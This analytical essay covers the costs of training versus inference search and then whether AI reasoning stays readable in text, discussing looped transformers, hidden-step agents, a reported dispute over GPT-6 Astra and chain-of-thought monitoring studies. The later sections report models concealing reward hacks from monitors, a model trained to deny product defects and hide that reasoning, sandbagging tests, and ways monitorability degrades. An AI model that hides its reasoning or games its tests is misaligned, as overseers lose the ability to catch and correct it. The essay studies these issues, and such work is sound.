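The starting date matters too. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest this is because companies can briefly charge extra for something nobody else offers. Ruiloba Portilla's estimate on another index, 73-fold a year, is close to that initial rate and may differ from the slower estimates for similar reasons. The choice of test can matter even more. An older analysis by Epoch AI found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold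 a year, depending on the test and the score.

Existing models hardly get cheaper, so nearly all the improvement comes from new ones. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, prices of continuing versions fell by 14% a year on a simple average. Weighted by use, they rose by about 11%, because two popular models launched at low prices and later became more expensive.

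Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in price. Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year, so if the price falls 13-fold a year, about a ninefold yearly fall is left to explain. Some of that comes from more efficient ways of running the same network, and some may come from thinner profit margins. Commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr asked how much of the fall investors are paying for by covering AI companies' losses. Epoch AI also lists three ways developers use training to reduce the work per answer: smaller models that match older large ones, distillation, and training that makes reasoning more concise. The falling price of a fixed capability is therefore partly a result of developers choosing training over search, and evidence that they keep doing so.

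It also limits what any one developer can gain. Suppose the cost of getting the same answer elsewhere falls by a factor of $g$ each year, and that use stays at $u$ a year. The total saving from training can then never exceed

$$\frac{u\,(c_0-c_1)}{\ln g}$$

however long the model stays in service. With $g=10$, that is about five months of savings at today's prices. The $10 million of training in the illustrative case would need more than 4.6 million uses a year, or it would never pay, although 2 million uses in total were enough when prices stood still. Growing use relaxes the limit, and a customer who can't switch models faces a much smaller $g$.

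Some of the cost of search may not fall with token prices. A second commenter on the article, Mira, expected the cost of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly, because it includes retries, verification and a person's approval. If testing each of the 100 samples costs 2 cents, a fivefold fall in token prices cuts the bill from $7 to $3, so training keeps more of its advantage.

### One expensive search, many cheap answers

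Distillation follows the same rule, except that the searches themselves become part of the training cost. Suppose a developer runs $m$ searches at a cost of $S$ each, spends $F_0$ on training a model on the results, and can then answer for $c$. Break-even comes at

$$n^*=\frac{mS+F_0}{S-c}$$

When a search costs far more than a direct answer and the training run is small, $n^*$ is close to $m$, so distillation pays for itself once customers have asked about as many questions as there were searches in the training set. With 10,000 searches at $5 each and a training run of $20,000 (again illustrative numbers), the break-even point is about 14,000 questions. If customers have already paid for those searches and the developer is allowed to reuse them, the break-even point falls to about 4,000.

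All this assumes that the distilled model does as well as the search, and often it doesn't. AlphaGo Zero is the clearest case. According to Forethought, its training stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the moves its own search would choose. By then the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with it. The Elo formula implies that the network alone would score about five points in a million games against the complete program.

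A developer can still keep most of the saving by using search as a fallback. Suppose the distilled model costs 5 cents per question and answers 70% correctly, and tests catch its failures. Sending only those failures to the $5 search brings the average cost to $1.55 per question, less than a third of the cost of searching every time.

Rivals can also distil a company's model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. A company that learns from another's answers avoids part of the search and much of the experimentation, so its $F$ is lower. MiniMax put a larger share of its R&D spending into final training runs than OpenAI, as one would expect of a company that skips experiments. But Z.ai's share was similar to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle whether copying reduces spending on experiments. When a rival copies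 a model, some of the savings go to the rival's customers rather than to those of the company that did the search.

Ord argues in his Forethought essay that if companies sell long searches directly to users, rather than using them inside the laboratory, their costs grow with every answer. A hundredfold increase in inference per task means the chips that trained a model can handle only 1% as many tasks on the day of its release. The business then looks less like software, where another customer costs almost nothing, and there may be more room for small companies. Customers who pay more also get better answers. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference.

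A laboratory can treat the same search as an investment, because it can train a model on the answers. Perhaps no customer would pay $5 for the answer to a routine practice problem, but a million such answers cost $5 million, which adds half a cent per question if the trained model answers a billion questions. Ord thinks repeated rounds of search and distillation may not take language models as far as they took AlphaGo Zero, because they might stall early or need ever larger networks. If they work, the finished weights become more valuable to steal, because a thief no longer has to pay for the search. Outsiders might also not notice the progress, because the laboratory can improve its models for some time before releasing any. Nor can they see it in R&D budgets, which combine this kind of inference with experiments and ordinary training.

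### What to train in and what to leave to search

Developers rarely face a straight choice between 100 samples and one. A simple model shows how much search should remain. Let each sample succeed with probability $p$, so that a loop with a perfect verifier needs $1/p$ samples on average, and let each doubling of $p$ cost $b$ in training. For $n$ uses at $c$ per sample, starting from $p_0$, the total cost is

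$$b\log_2\frac{p}{p_0}+\frac{nc}{p}$$

and it is lowest when

$$\frac{1}{p}=\frac{b}{nc\ln 2}$$

A task with ten times as many uses should therefore get a tenth as many samples per use. If doubling $p$ costs $1 million and a sample costs 5 cents, a task with 100,000 uses should get about 290 samples per use, one with a million uses about 29, and one with 10 million about three. At around 29 million uses, the number falls to one and the search loop is no longer needed. In practice, doublings probably get more expensive as $p$ rises, so popular tasks would keep somewhat more search than this calculation implies.

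The number of uses should include every task that benefits from the same training. Learning to check one's own code helps with calendars, games and tax software, so it is worth training into the model even if no single application would justify the cost. Much of the capability needed for a rare task, such as refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, can likewise come from training done for other tasks, at no extra cost. The questions only need to be similar. If customers keep asking exactly the same question, the company can store the answer and needs neither training nor another search.

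Some tasks should be trained into the model even at modest volumes. A developer may have a reliable verifier during training that customers lack, such as a collection of problems with known answers, and the trained model can then answer without one. Training also makes sense when a failed attempt does harm. For example, an agent that sends payments can't search at run time by sending a hundred of them and keeping the best one.

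Loops should stay where the necessary information exists only at run time. However well trained a coding agent is, it still has to run the tests to find out whether today's version of a customer's program passes them. Loops should also stay for rules and software that change faster than the developer can retrain the model, and for one-off problems with a cheap, reliable verifier, which include most of the mathematical searches of 2026. An organisation that values a loop's readable record should count losing it as a disadvantage of training.

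Most products end up combining run-time search with trained capability, in proportions that change as use grows. A new feature can start with an expensive search loop while demand is uncertain. If people use it, the loop's verified answers become training data, and the model learns to handle the common cases without search.

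## Reasoning that moves inside the network

A model that starts using fewer tokens to answer may have learned to skip some of the work. It may also be doing more of the work within each forward pass, where it leaves no text to read. How much reasoning fits in one forward pass depends partly on the network's depth, which is the number of layers the input goes through.

### Why depth limits the steps

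Each layer works on the previous layer's output. A layer can do a huge number of calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. Suppose a puzzle has a table that replaces each number with another. The player starts at 17, looks it up and finds 42, looks up 42 and finds 8, and has to report the number reached after 200 lookups. If each lookup takes one layer, a network with 100 layers completes only half of them before it has to produce a token. Wider layers don't help with this method, since they only add calculations that run side by side.

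As Hashim explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), a model can get round the limit by writing. It can do 50 lookups, write down the number it has reached, and start the next forward pass from that number at the first layer. If a network has $L$ layers, a direct answer can use at most $L$ layers in sequence, while an answer after $T$ written tokens can use about $L \times T$. With 100 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is about 100,000 layers in sequence.

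A model can send information from its last layer back to its first only by writing a token. Later forward passes can also read internal numbers from earlier ones, but each layer takes input only from the layer below, so this information only moves up through the network. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, while the last layer outputs thousands of numbers. This bottleneck keeps long reasoning in words, which is why some researchers want to bypass it.

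A network's depth limits how many steps it can take in sequence, but training may find a method that needs fewer. In the lookup puzzle, a network could first work out where two lookups lead from every number in the table, then four, then eight, doubling each round. A wide layer can update all the entries at once, so about eight rounds would cover the 200 lookups.

### What models can do without writing

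Depth alone doesn't show how much a model can work out before it writes. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, June 2026) tested this directly in 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). Prompts and strict output formats kept the models from writing any reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before their answers. The 43 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related subjects such as hiding messages in text.

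The team measured the difficulty of a question by how long people take to solve it with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks came with human times. The team timed small groups of people on others, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest from examples. For each model they then fitted a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log t)}}$$

where $t$ is the human solving time and $a$ and $b$ are constants for that model. The model succeeds half the time when $\log t=a/b$, and this value of $t$ is its time horizon. For example, a model that solves 80% of one-minute questions and 20% of nine-minute questions has a horizon of three minutes.

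GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Across the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. The team calculated the interval by resampling the benchmarks, questions and answers 10,000 times.

They also measured difficulty by the number of tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve a question, counting its shortest successful attempt out of eight. Without writing any reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer about half of the questions that had taken o3-mini 1,500 tokens. The token count at which models could answer half of the questions this way doubled every 437 days (341 to 571). So training has replaced a fair amount of written reasoning, although part of GPT-5.5's advantage may be that it remembers more facts.

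Ward and colleagues compare their result with the 182-day doubling time that the evaluator METR found for software tasks, where models could write out their reasoning. At these rates, the horizon with written reasoning quadruples each year, while the horizon without it roughly doubles. The two trends separate after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute this to written reasoning, which they think has produced most of the capability gains since then.

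The evidence for a difference in speed is weaker than the two headline figures suggest, because 182 days lies inside the interval of 167 to 691 days. The interval for the token measure excludes 182 days, but it leaves out the uncertainty in o3-mini's token counts. The tasks also differ. METR tested agents that could use tools over many steps, so better tool use would lengthen their horizon even if written reasoning had not improved. In the study without written reasoning, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days depending on the subject.

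In both studies, human time is only a rough guide to the number of steps. A question can take a person three minutes because it needs many small calculations, or because they struggle to remember a fact that a model recalls at once. Both horizons also describe tasks on which the model fails half the time. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately, so the test may understate what they could do with practice.

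Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. That is probably too short for a long plan to gain power. If the trend continues, they expect about 25 minutes by 2030.

### Running the same layers again

A developer can make a network deeper by adding layers, but each one brings more weights to store. A looped transformer gains depth by running the same layers repeatedly. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion weights and trained it on about 800 billion tokens. It produces a token in three stages:

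1. Two layers, the prelude, turn the input text $x$ into lists of numbers, $e$.
2. Four layers, the core, start from a random state $s_0$ and combine it with $e$ to produce a new state. The core then runs again on the new state, for $r$ repetitions in all.
3. Two more layers, the coda, turn the final state into probabilities $p$ for the next token.

In symbols, with $P$, $R$ and $C$ for the three parts,

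$$e=P(x),\qquad s_i=R(e,s_{i-1})\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,r,\qquad p=C(s_r)$$

The core receives $e$ at every repetition, so the question stays available while the state changes. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, a method that improves a guess using the same data at each step. With 32 repetitions, the input goes through $2+4\times 32+2=132$ layers, although the network stores only eight.

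During training, the team varied the number of repetitions at random around an average of 32. This taught the model to work with different amounts of computation, so whoever runs it can choose $r$ after training. The repetitions are another form of inference compute, like extra samples or a longer chain of thought, but they produce no additional text.

Looping saves weights, but it saves little arithmetic. If the core has $N_{\text{core}}$ weights and the other layers have $N_{\text{fixed}}$, each token takes about

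$$2\,(N_{\text{fixed}}+r\,N_{\text{core}})$$

operations. Here both numbers are about 1.5 billion, with the rest of the weights in the table that converts tokens into numbers. At 32 repetitions, the model needs as much computation per token as an ordinary network with about 50 billion weights. It takes far less memory than such a network, and chips working together have fewer weights to exchange, which can matter a great deal on a large cluster.

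The next table compares the model at different numbers of repetitions with OLMo-7B-0424, an ordinary open model. All three tests are multiple-choice. ARC-Easy covers school science, HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, and MMLU covers many academic subjects. Guessing would score 25% on each.

| Model | Computation per token, as equivalent weights | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU |
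|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 4 repetitions | 7.5 billion | 49.1% | 43.5% | 23.4% |
| Looped, 8 repetitions | 13.5 billion | 65.1% | 58.5% | 25.3% |
| Looped, 16 repetitions | 25.5 billion | 69.5% | 64.7% | 31.3% |
| Looped, 32 repetitions | 49.5 billion | 69.9% | 65.2% | 31.4% |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 7 billion | 75.1% | 77.2% | 47.5% |

The first few repetitions help a lot, but going from 16 to 32 nearly doubles the computation and raises the score by less than one percentage point. OLMo scored higher than the looped model with about a seventh of the computation per token. It also took no more computation to train. OLMo's training took about $8.6\times10^{22}$ operations by the usual $6ND$ formula, while the looped model's forward passes alone took about $8\times10^{22}$, before any adjustment of the weights.

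OLMo's lead partly reflects the training data. Geiping and colleagues trained their model mostly on code and mathematics, and they had enough computing time for only one large run, so they could not tune the mixture. Still, these results give a developer little reason to use 32 repetitions to save computation.

Later designs have mostly used fewer repetitions. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 essay by one of the researchers behind the June study, includes an AI-written summary of the literature. According to the summary, a 2025 model called Ouro used four repetitions, and Loopie, the largest looped model as of July 2026 with 20 billion weights, used two. Earlier work had usually found that, for the same amount of computation, increasing the number of weights helped more than increasing the number of repetitions. Designers can make the layers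 narrower to offset the computation of a second pass, but this saves only a modest amount of training compute.

### Alternating hidden and written steps

A looped transformer still has to write a token before its next forward pass. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, removed this requirement for part of the reasoning. Their agents write ordinary text until they produce a special token that switches them into hidden mode. From then on, the last layer's output $h_t$ goes straight back to the first layer as the next input, after a small adapter has converted it into the right form:

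$$e_{t+1}=h_t+W_2\,\sigma(W_1h_t)$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are the adapter's weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple fixed function. Each hidden step takes one forward pass, as a written token does, but carries forward a long list of numbers instead of a word. When the adapter's output is closest to the token that marks the end of hidden mode, the agent starts writing again. It needs text to run a program or search the web, because those tools can't read its internal numbers.

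Ordinary training can process a whole passage at once because all the words are already known. Hidden steps prevent this, because each depends on the network's output at the previous one. The team therefore ran every example twice. The first run used the real text and recorded the adapter's outputs at the hidden positions, and the second replaced the words there with those outputs. They applied this to existing Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, so they didn't have to pretrain a model.

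Reinforcement learning came next. It normally adjusts the probabilities of the tokens a model has sampled, but a hidden step has no such probability. The team's solution was to treat the probability of a complete attempt $\tau$ as the product over its written tokens only,

$$\pi(\tau\mid x)=\prod_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\pi(y_t\mid x,\tau_{<t})$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of written positions. The reward covered correct answers, valid formatting and the use of several tools. Nothing in it favoured hidden reasoning, yet the 14-billion-weight agent moved more and more of its work into hidden mode during training. Developers may therefore lose written reasoning without setting out to reduce it, once the network has another way to reason.

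The hybrid agents used 35.5% to 54.7% fewer tokens than agents that reason only in text, ran 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast and cost 2.7 to 3.7 times less to run. The smallest hybrid agent needed about 1,200 steps, 29% of them hidden, while its text-only counterpart needed 1,900. About 350 hidden steps therefore replaced roughly 1,050 written tokens, or about three tokens per hidden step.

It is less clear that the hidden steps improved the answers. On the mathematics tests, the gains over the best text-trained agents were within the margin of error. On GAIA, a test of research tasks that require tools, the hybrid agent with 8 billion weights scored 43.7%, compared with 38.8% for its best text-trained rival. But when Zou and colleagues removed the reward for using several tools, the hybrid agent's score fell to 38.8% as well.

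They then interfered with the hidden steps of the largest agent while it worked on 500 mathematics problems:

| Change to the hidden steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.2% |
| Replace each with its nearest word | 87.2% |
| Prevent hidden mode | 78.8% |
| Replace with steps from another problem | 48.6% |

The last row is good evidence that the agent uses the content of the hidden steps. The second row suggests that nearly all of the useful content can be put into words. If so, much of the saving may come from more concise reasoning, which a developer could also train a model to do in ordinary text. It would also mean that people can read the hidden steps by looking up the word nearest to each, as the team did.

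That may not hold in other systems. During the first stage of training, the team pushed the hidden steps towards the words of a written solution, and a developer who left this out might get steps with no nearby words. The agents are also small. Zou and colleagues had to extend the software that runs language models to support hidden steps across several turns, which adds to the work of adopting the method.

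### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had worked on the June study, as writing that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

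Others reacted similarly. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thought the company might be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to learn how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Several experts worried less about Astra than about what would follow if looping became normal and competitors took it further.

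Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied in a post on 2 September that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that such monitoring was becoming less reliable for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. He did not deny in the post that Astra uses looping. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to the post.

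OpenAI has therefore confirmed a limit on depth, but the claim that the model loops relies on The Information's source. Kahn treats the looping as established and describes OpenAI researchers as saying that they had limited its use, which goes further than Pachocki's quoted words. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* gives three or four repetitions as a guess, inferred only from the factor of two. Some reports suggested that OpenAI had deliberately made the model's reasoning less visible to gain capability. TNW (2026) noted on 5 September that the company had not confirmed this.

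Hashim takes Pachocki's figure, a factor of two, to mean that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning, since GPT-4 could do little in one step. That is probably right for long problems. Under one proposed definition, a model relies mainly on text unless it can reason through more than 100,000 sequential operations without using words. A forward pass of the older GPT-3 has about 400, so repeating a network like that 200 times would give about 80,000, which is still under the limit.

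But such a generous limit may offer little protection. Geoffrey Irving asked specialists in circuit complexity, and reports that they think a limit on depth has to be very low to restrict much. The lookup puzzle shows why, since its shortcut replaced 200 rounds with eight well-chosen ones.

The June study also compared open models of different depths and found that models with about 1.3 times as many layers had twice the time horizon. If that held for Astra, twice the depth would make the horizon about six times as long. The researchers have little confidence in the exact figure, because the models differed in other ways and repeated layers probably help less than new ones.

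Greenblatt had asked whether Astra was an unusually large jump in reasoning without text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, suggests that it was, at least in mathematics. The UK's AI Security Institute measured Astra's horizon on competition problems without a chain of thought at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At one doubling every 373 days, a gain of that size would take just over three years.

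The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. It also tested Astra only on mathematics, so 30.9 minutes isn't directly comparable with the three minutes for GPT-5.5 in the June study. But contamination probably doesn't explain the whole result, because OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models. On the day of release, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

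None of this establishes that looping was the cause. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain a related change, Astra's greater ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought. That statement doesn't cover Astra's jump in ability without a chain of thought, where extra depth should help. Better training could also have produced the jump, since GPT-5.5 and its predecessors had been improving at the same kind of task for years.

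**Whether looping is special.** One reply to the alarm is that any larger model has the same effect. Looping adds computation before each token, just as extra layers do, and the model can still write a chain of thought. A network that does more computation per token usually needs fewer tokens, as the comparison of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models showed. So a 32-layer network run twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer network run once.

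This argument works well for comparing two finished models of equal depth, but it is weaker as a prediction of what developers will do next. Adding layers to an ordinary network makes the whole training run more expensive, and the network's depth is then fixed. A looped network may let its developer train with few repetitions and use more later, perhaps after a little extra training. Greenblatt worried that Astra might allow this, with the number of repetitions currently set low, and that OpenAI could raise it under competitive pressure. Geiping's model did run with 64 repetitions after training with an average of 32. Other looped models became unpredictable when run with more repetitions than in training, so raising the number may not work on Astra even if OpenAI can change it.

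Running more repetitions would also cost money on every token. If the looped layers account for most of the computation, going from three repetitions to 30 makes each token nearly ten times as expensive. A developer would do better to spend that money on a longer chain of thought or more samples, unless the extra repetitions helped at least as much. In Geiping's model, most of the benefit came in the first 16 repetitions. In the hybrid agents, by contrast, a hidden step took about as much computation as a written token and replaced three of them. If larger models show a similar saving, developers will be more tempted to carry hidden states from one step to the next than to run the same layers dozens of times.

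## Whether developers will pay to keep reasoning inspectable

Reasoning in words takes more tokens than reasoning inside the network, and the developer pays for those tokens on every answer. Whether they are worth the money depends on what people can learn from reading them.

Anyone with the log of an outer loop can rerun the selection and find out why one program beat another. But if all the programs were based on the same misreading of the problem, the log wouldn't show why.

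A chain of thought may contain the misreading in a specific sentence, but it may also leave out what mattered. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

Some omissions from a model's written reasoning are harmless. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A reader who knows this can still follow the working. Guan and colleagues therefore ask only whether a reader can predict the model's behaviour. They consider a complete account of the computation unnecessary for this, and perhaps impossible to measure.

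### OpenAI's tests and the monitorability tax

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 tests of this kind. In each, a second model, the monitor, reads what the first model produced and tries to predict something about the first model's behaviour.

Intervention tests change the input, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can identify why the model's behaviour changed. Process tests use problems with only a few routes to the solution. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor searches the model's reasoning or actions for signs of behaviour that researchers can confirm independently, such as writing a program that cheats its tests.

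The score multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, even though it catches every real case.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. They also improved more when given extra compute. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. The main weakness was on a test about flattering the user, where scores were very low.

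OpenAI then looked at what developers give up to keep reasoning readable. It trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, used the same problems for each model's reinforcement learning, and ran them at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" both for the extra inference compute the small model needs to match the large one and for the slight loss in answer quality, at equal compute, compared with letting the large model reason for longer.

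OpenAI's summary gives no figure for either drawback, but exchange rates between training and inference compute in language models allow a rough estimate of the extra compute. Ruiloba Portilla's token counts implied that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs roughly four to ten times the inference compute to match a larger one. At those rates, an answer that costs 10 cents from the large model would cost between 40 cents and a dollar from the small one. The customer would probably wait longer too, which OpenAI leaves out of its comparison. Some of this may not be an extra cost, because heavy use already gives developers a reason to choose smaller networks.

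OpenAI trained each model in the experiment only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The accuracy tests covered the same subjects as the training, so the small models might do worse on unfamiliar work.

Asking follow-up questions is less expensive. After a model has answered, the operator can ask whether it used the hint or did anything "sketchy", and let the monitor read the new chain of thought. This improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short. Following up on 2% of answers would raise the bill by 2% if each follow-up cost as much as the original answer. The replies alone helped the monitor less than the chains of thought behind them, which revealed things the replies left out.

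Such tests can also raise false alarms. One test for sandbagging (doing badly on purpose) showed a drop in score late in a reinforcement learning run. Guan and colleagues traced the drop to chance. By then the model had almost stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was checking ordinary mistakes for intent. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a change to the input had any effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. This correction leaves too few valid cases to report a result after about step 600, so the test can't show whether monitorability fell or held steady after that point.

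### How training damages the record, and what repairs cost

Developers can make reasoning less readable by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalised reward hacking, or earning the reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and no product used the model.

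According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. A team that only counted hacking-related terms would have recorded a large improvement over the same period.

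In a comparable run that excluded the reasoning from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was the likely cause. Google cited the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Guan and colleagues report that OpenAI also aims to avoid strong direct pressure on chains of thought. Avoiding this pressure adds nothing to the cost of an answer, but the developer gives up a way of discouraging bad behaviour.

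Pressure to write less, such as a penalty for long reasoning, is harder to give up, because shorter reasoning saves money. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured what such a penalty does and tried to repair the damage with another round of training. For each question $x$, the model writes $n$ chains of thought $z_k$, each followed by an answer $o_k$. The reward for pair $i$ is

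$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right]$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities and $|o_i|$ is the length of the answer. The reward is high when an answer is much likelier after its own chain of thought than after the others. If a program has a probability of 0.6 after its own chain and 0.2 on average over the group, the bracket is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If every chain makes the program equally likely, the bracket is zero, and reading the chain gives no clue about which program will follow.

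The team focused the training on the least informative chains. They also penalised the model for changing the answers it gives after a given chain, to discourage it from developing a private code. The training uses no monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one.

They first trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly. On GPQA Diamond, this lowered a judge's rating of the reasoning's readability from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair recovered 56% of that loss and gave up 20% of the saving in tokens. On AIME it recovered only 24% of the loss and gave up 27% of the saving. Simply rewarding longer reasoning was competitive with the repair in this experiment, so after compression the main cost of readable reasoning seems to be the tokens.

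The method did much better than a length reward on two models that had learned to conceal something. One was a small programming model that wrote code to pass the visible tests while hiding that the code didn't work in general. The other, a version of gpt-oss-120b, denied product defects to customers. It had learned to hide this reasoning through training on documents that described a monitor and the threat of a shutdown.

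| Model | Misbehaviour | Share caught by the monitor | Misbehaviour not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, before repair | 86.3% | 1.4% | about 85% |
| Programming, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | about 17% |
| Customer support, before repair | 55.6% | 39.5% | about 34% |
| Customer support, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | about 2% |

The last column is the misbehaviour rate multiplied by the share of misbehaviour that the monitor missed. In the programming experiment, false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9% of honest answers. Most of the improvement came from better behaviour, because the repaired model more often planned and wrote correct code. A model trained to write equally long chains without the new reward still hid nearly all its hacks. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the repair survives further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

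Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning easier or harder to monitor. OpenAI found that monitorability rose early and then changed little in two of its own large training runs. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) reports a similar early rise in two small models, but its size depended on the training problems. Problems about following detailed instructions helped most. Adding them after other training raised the best monitorability score from 0.54 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the other, although these runs also had 1,200 steps instead of 800. Training only on science problems made one model harder to monitor on several tests, and better task performance didn't always bring more readable reasoning. Allowing longer answers during training could also hold monitorability back, even when it raised accuracy.

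Better pretraining is a more serious problem, because no developer wants to do without it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models can do more without written reasoning when their base model predicts text better, as measured by lower perplexity. Some changes to the architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, as can training on text written by other models. OpenAI concludes that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models scale.

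Both measures are indirect, because a model that can solve a problem silently or disguise its reasoning might not do either. According to Anwar and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon generally writes its reasoning down but can suppress information when told to.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models had little control over their chains of thought. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as an exception, with more control than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test didn't exist yet.

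draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also links lower perplexity to better performance without written reasoning, and asks every leading laboratory to publish its own figures. A developer could avoid this effect by settling for a weaker base model. That would be a far larger sacrifice than a longer chain of thought, and competitors would be free not to make it.

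### Older arguments about competition

The debate over whether inspectable systems can compete began before reasoning models existed. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that building search into a system may reduce the pressure on its network to learn its own. If a tree search already explores the possible moves, the network gains less by exploring them internally. On this view, networks used within a strong hand-written search should contain less hidden search than networks that act without one.

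Some evidence fits the second half of that prediction. o3 learned to write slow programs to check its fast ones, though no engineer had built a loop for this, and Anwar and colleagues cite a network that learned to form and refine plans for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with no search program attached. But these cases don't show that a search program would have prevented the learning. AlphaZero complicates the argument, because its training pushed the network to reproduce the results of a hand-written search. Zou and colleagues' hybrid agents had outside tools and still moved more of their reasoning into hidden steps. A proper test would train the same network with and without a search program and compare what happens inside, which none of these experiments did.

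In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argues that systems that only advise people will lose to systems that act, partly because waiting for a person's approval is slow and expensive. He also argues that a system that can choose what to compute, which data to collect and when to stop can learn to make those choices well, so it should become better even at giving advice. Developers who keep such decisions in fixed source code should therefore fall behind.

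Much of what happened in programming and mathematics fits this well. o3 beat the elaborate selection procedure around o1-ioi, coding agents now choose which files to open, and Claude coordinated its own subagents in its work on the zeta function. Chess is the clearest exception, since Stockfish still wins with a search written in ordinary source code, though chess is unusual in having exact rules and fast steps. Nvidia's olympiad loops also used source code to control generation, checking and revision, and they improved the results.

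Gwern's argument, though, is about who makes the decisions and has little bearing on whether people can read them. o3 made its choices in written text. An agent can replace a tool without any loss of readable reasoning, as long as words are the most efficient way for it to reason.

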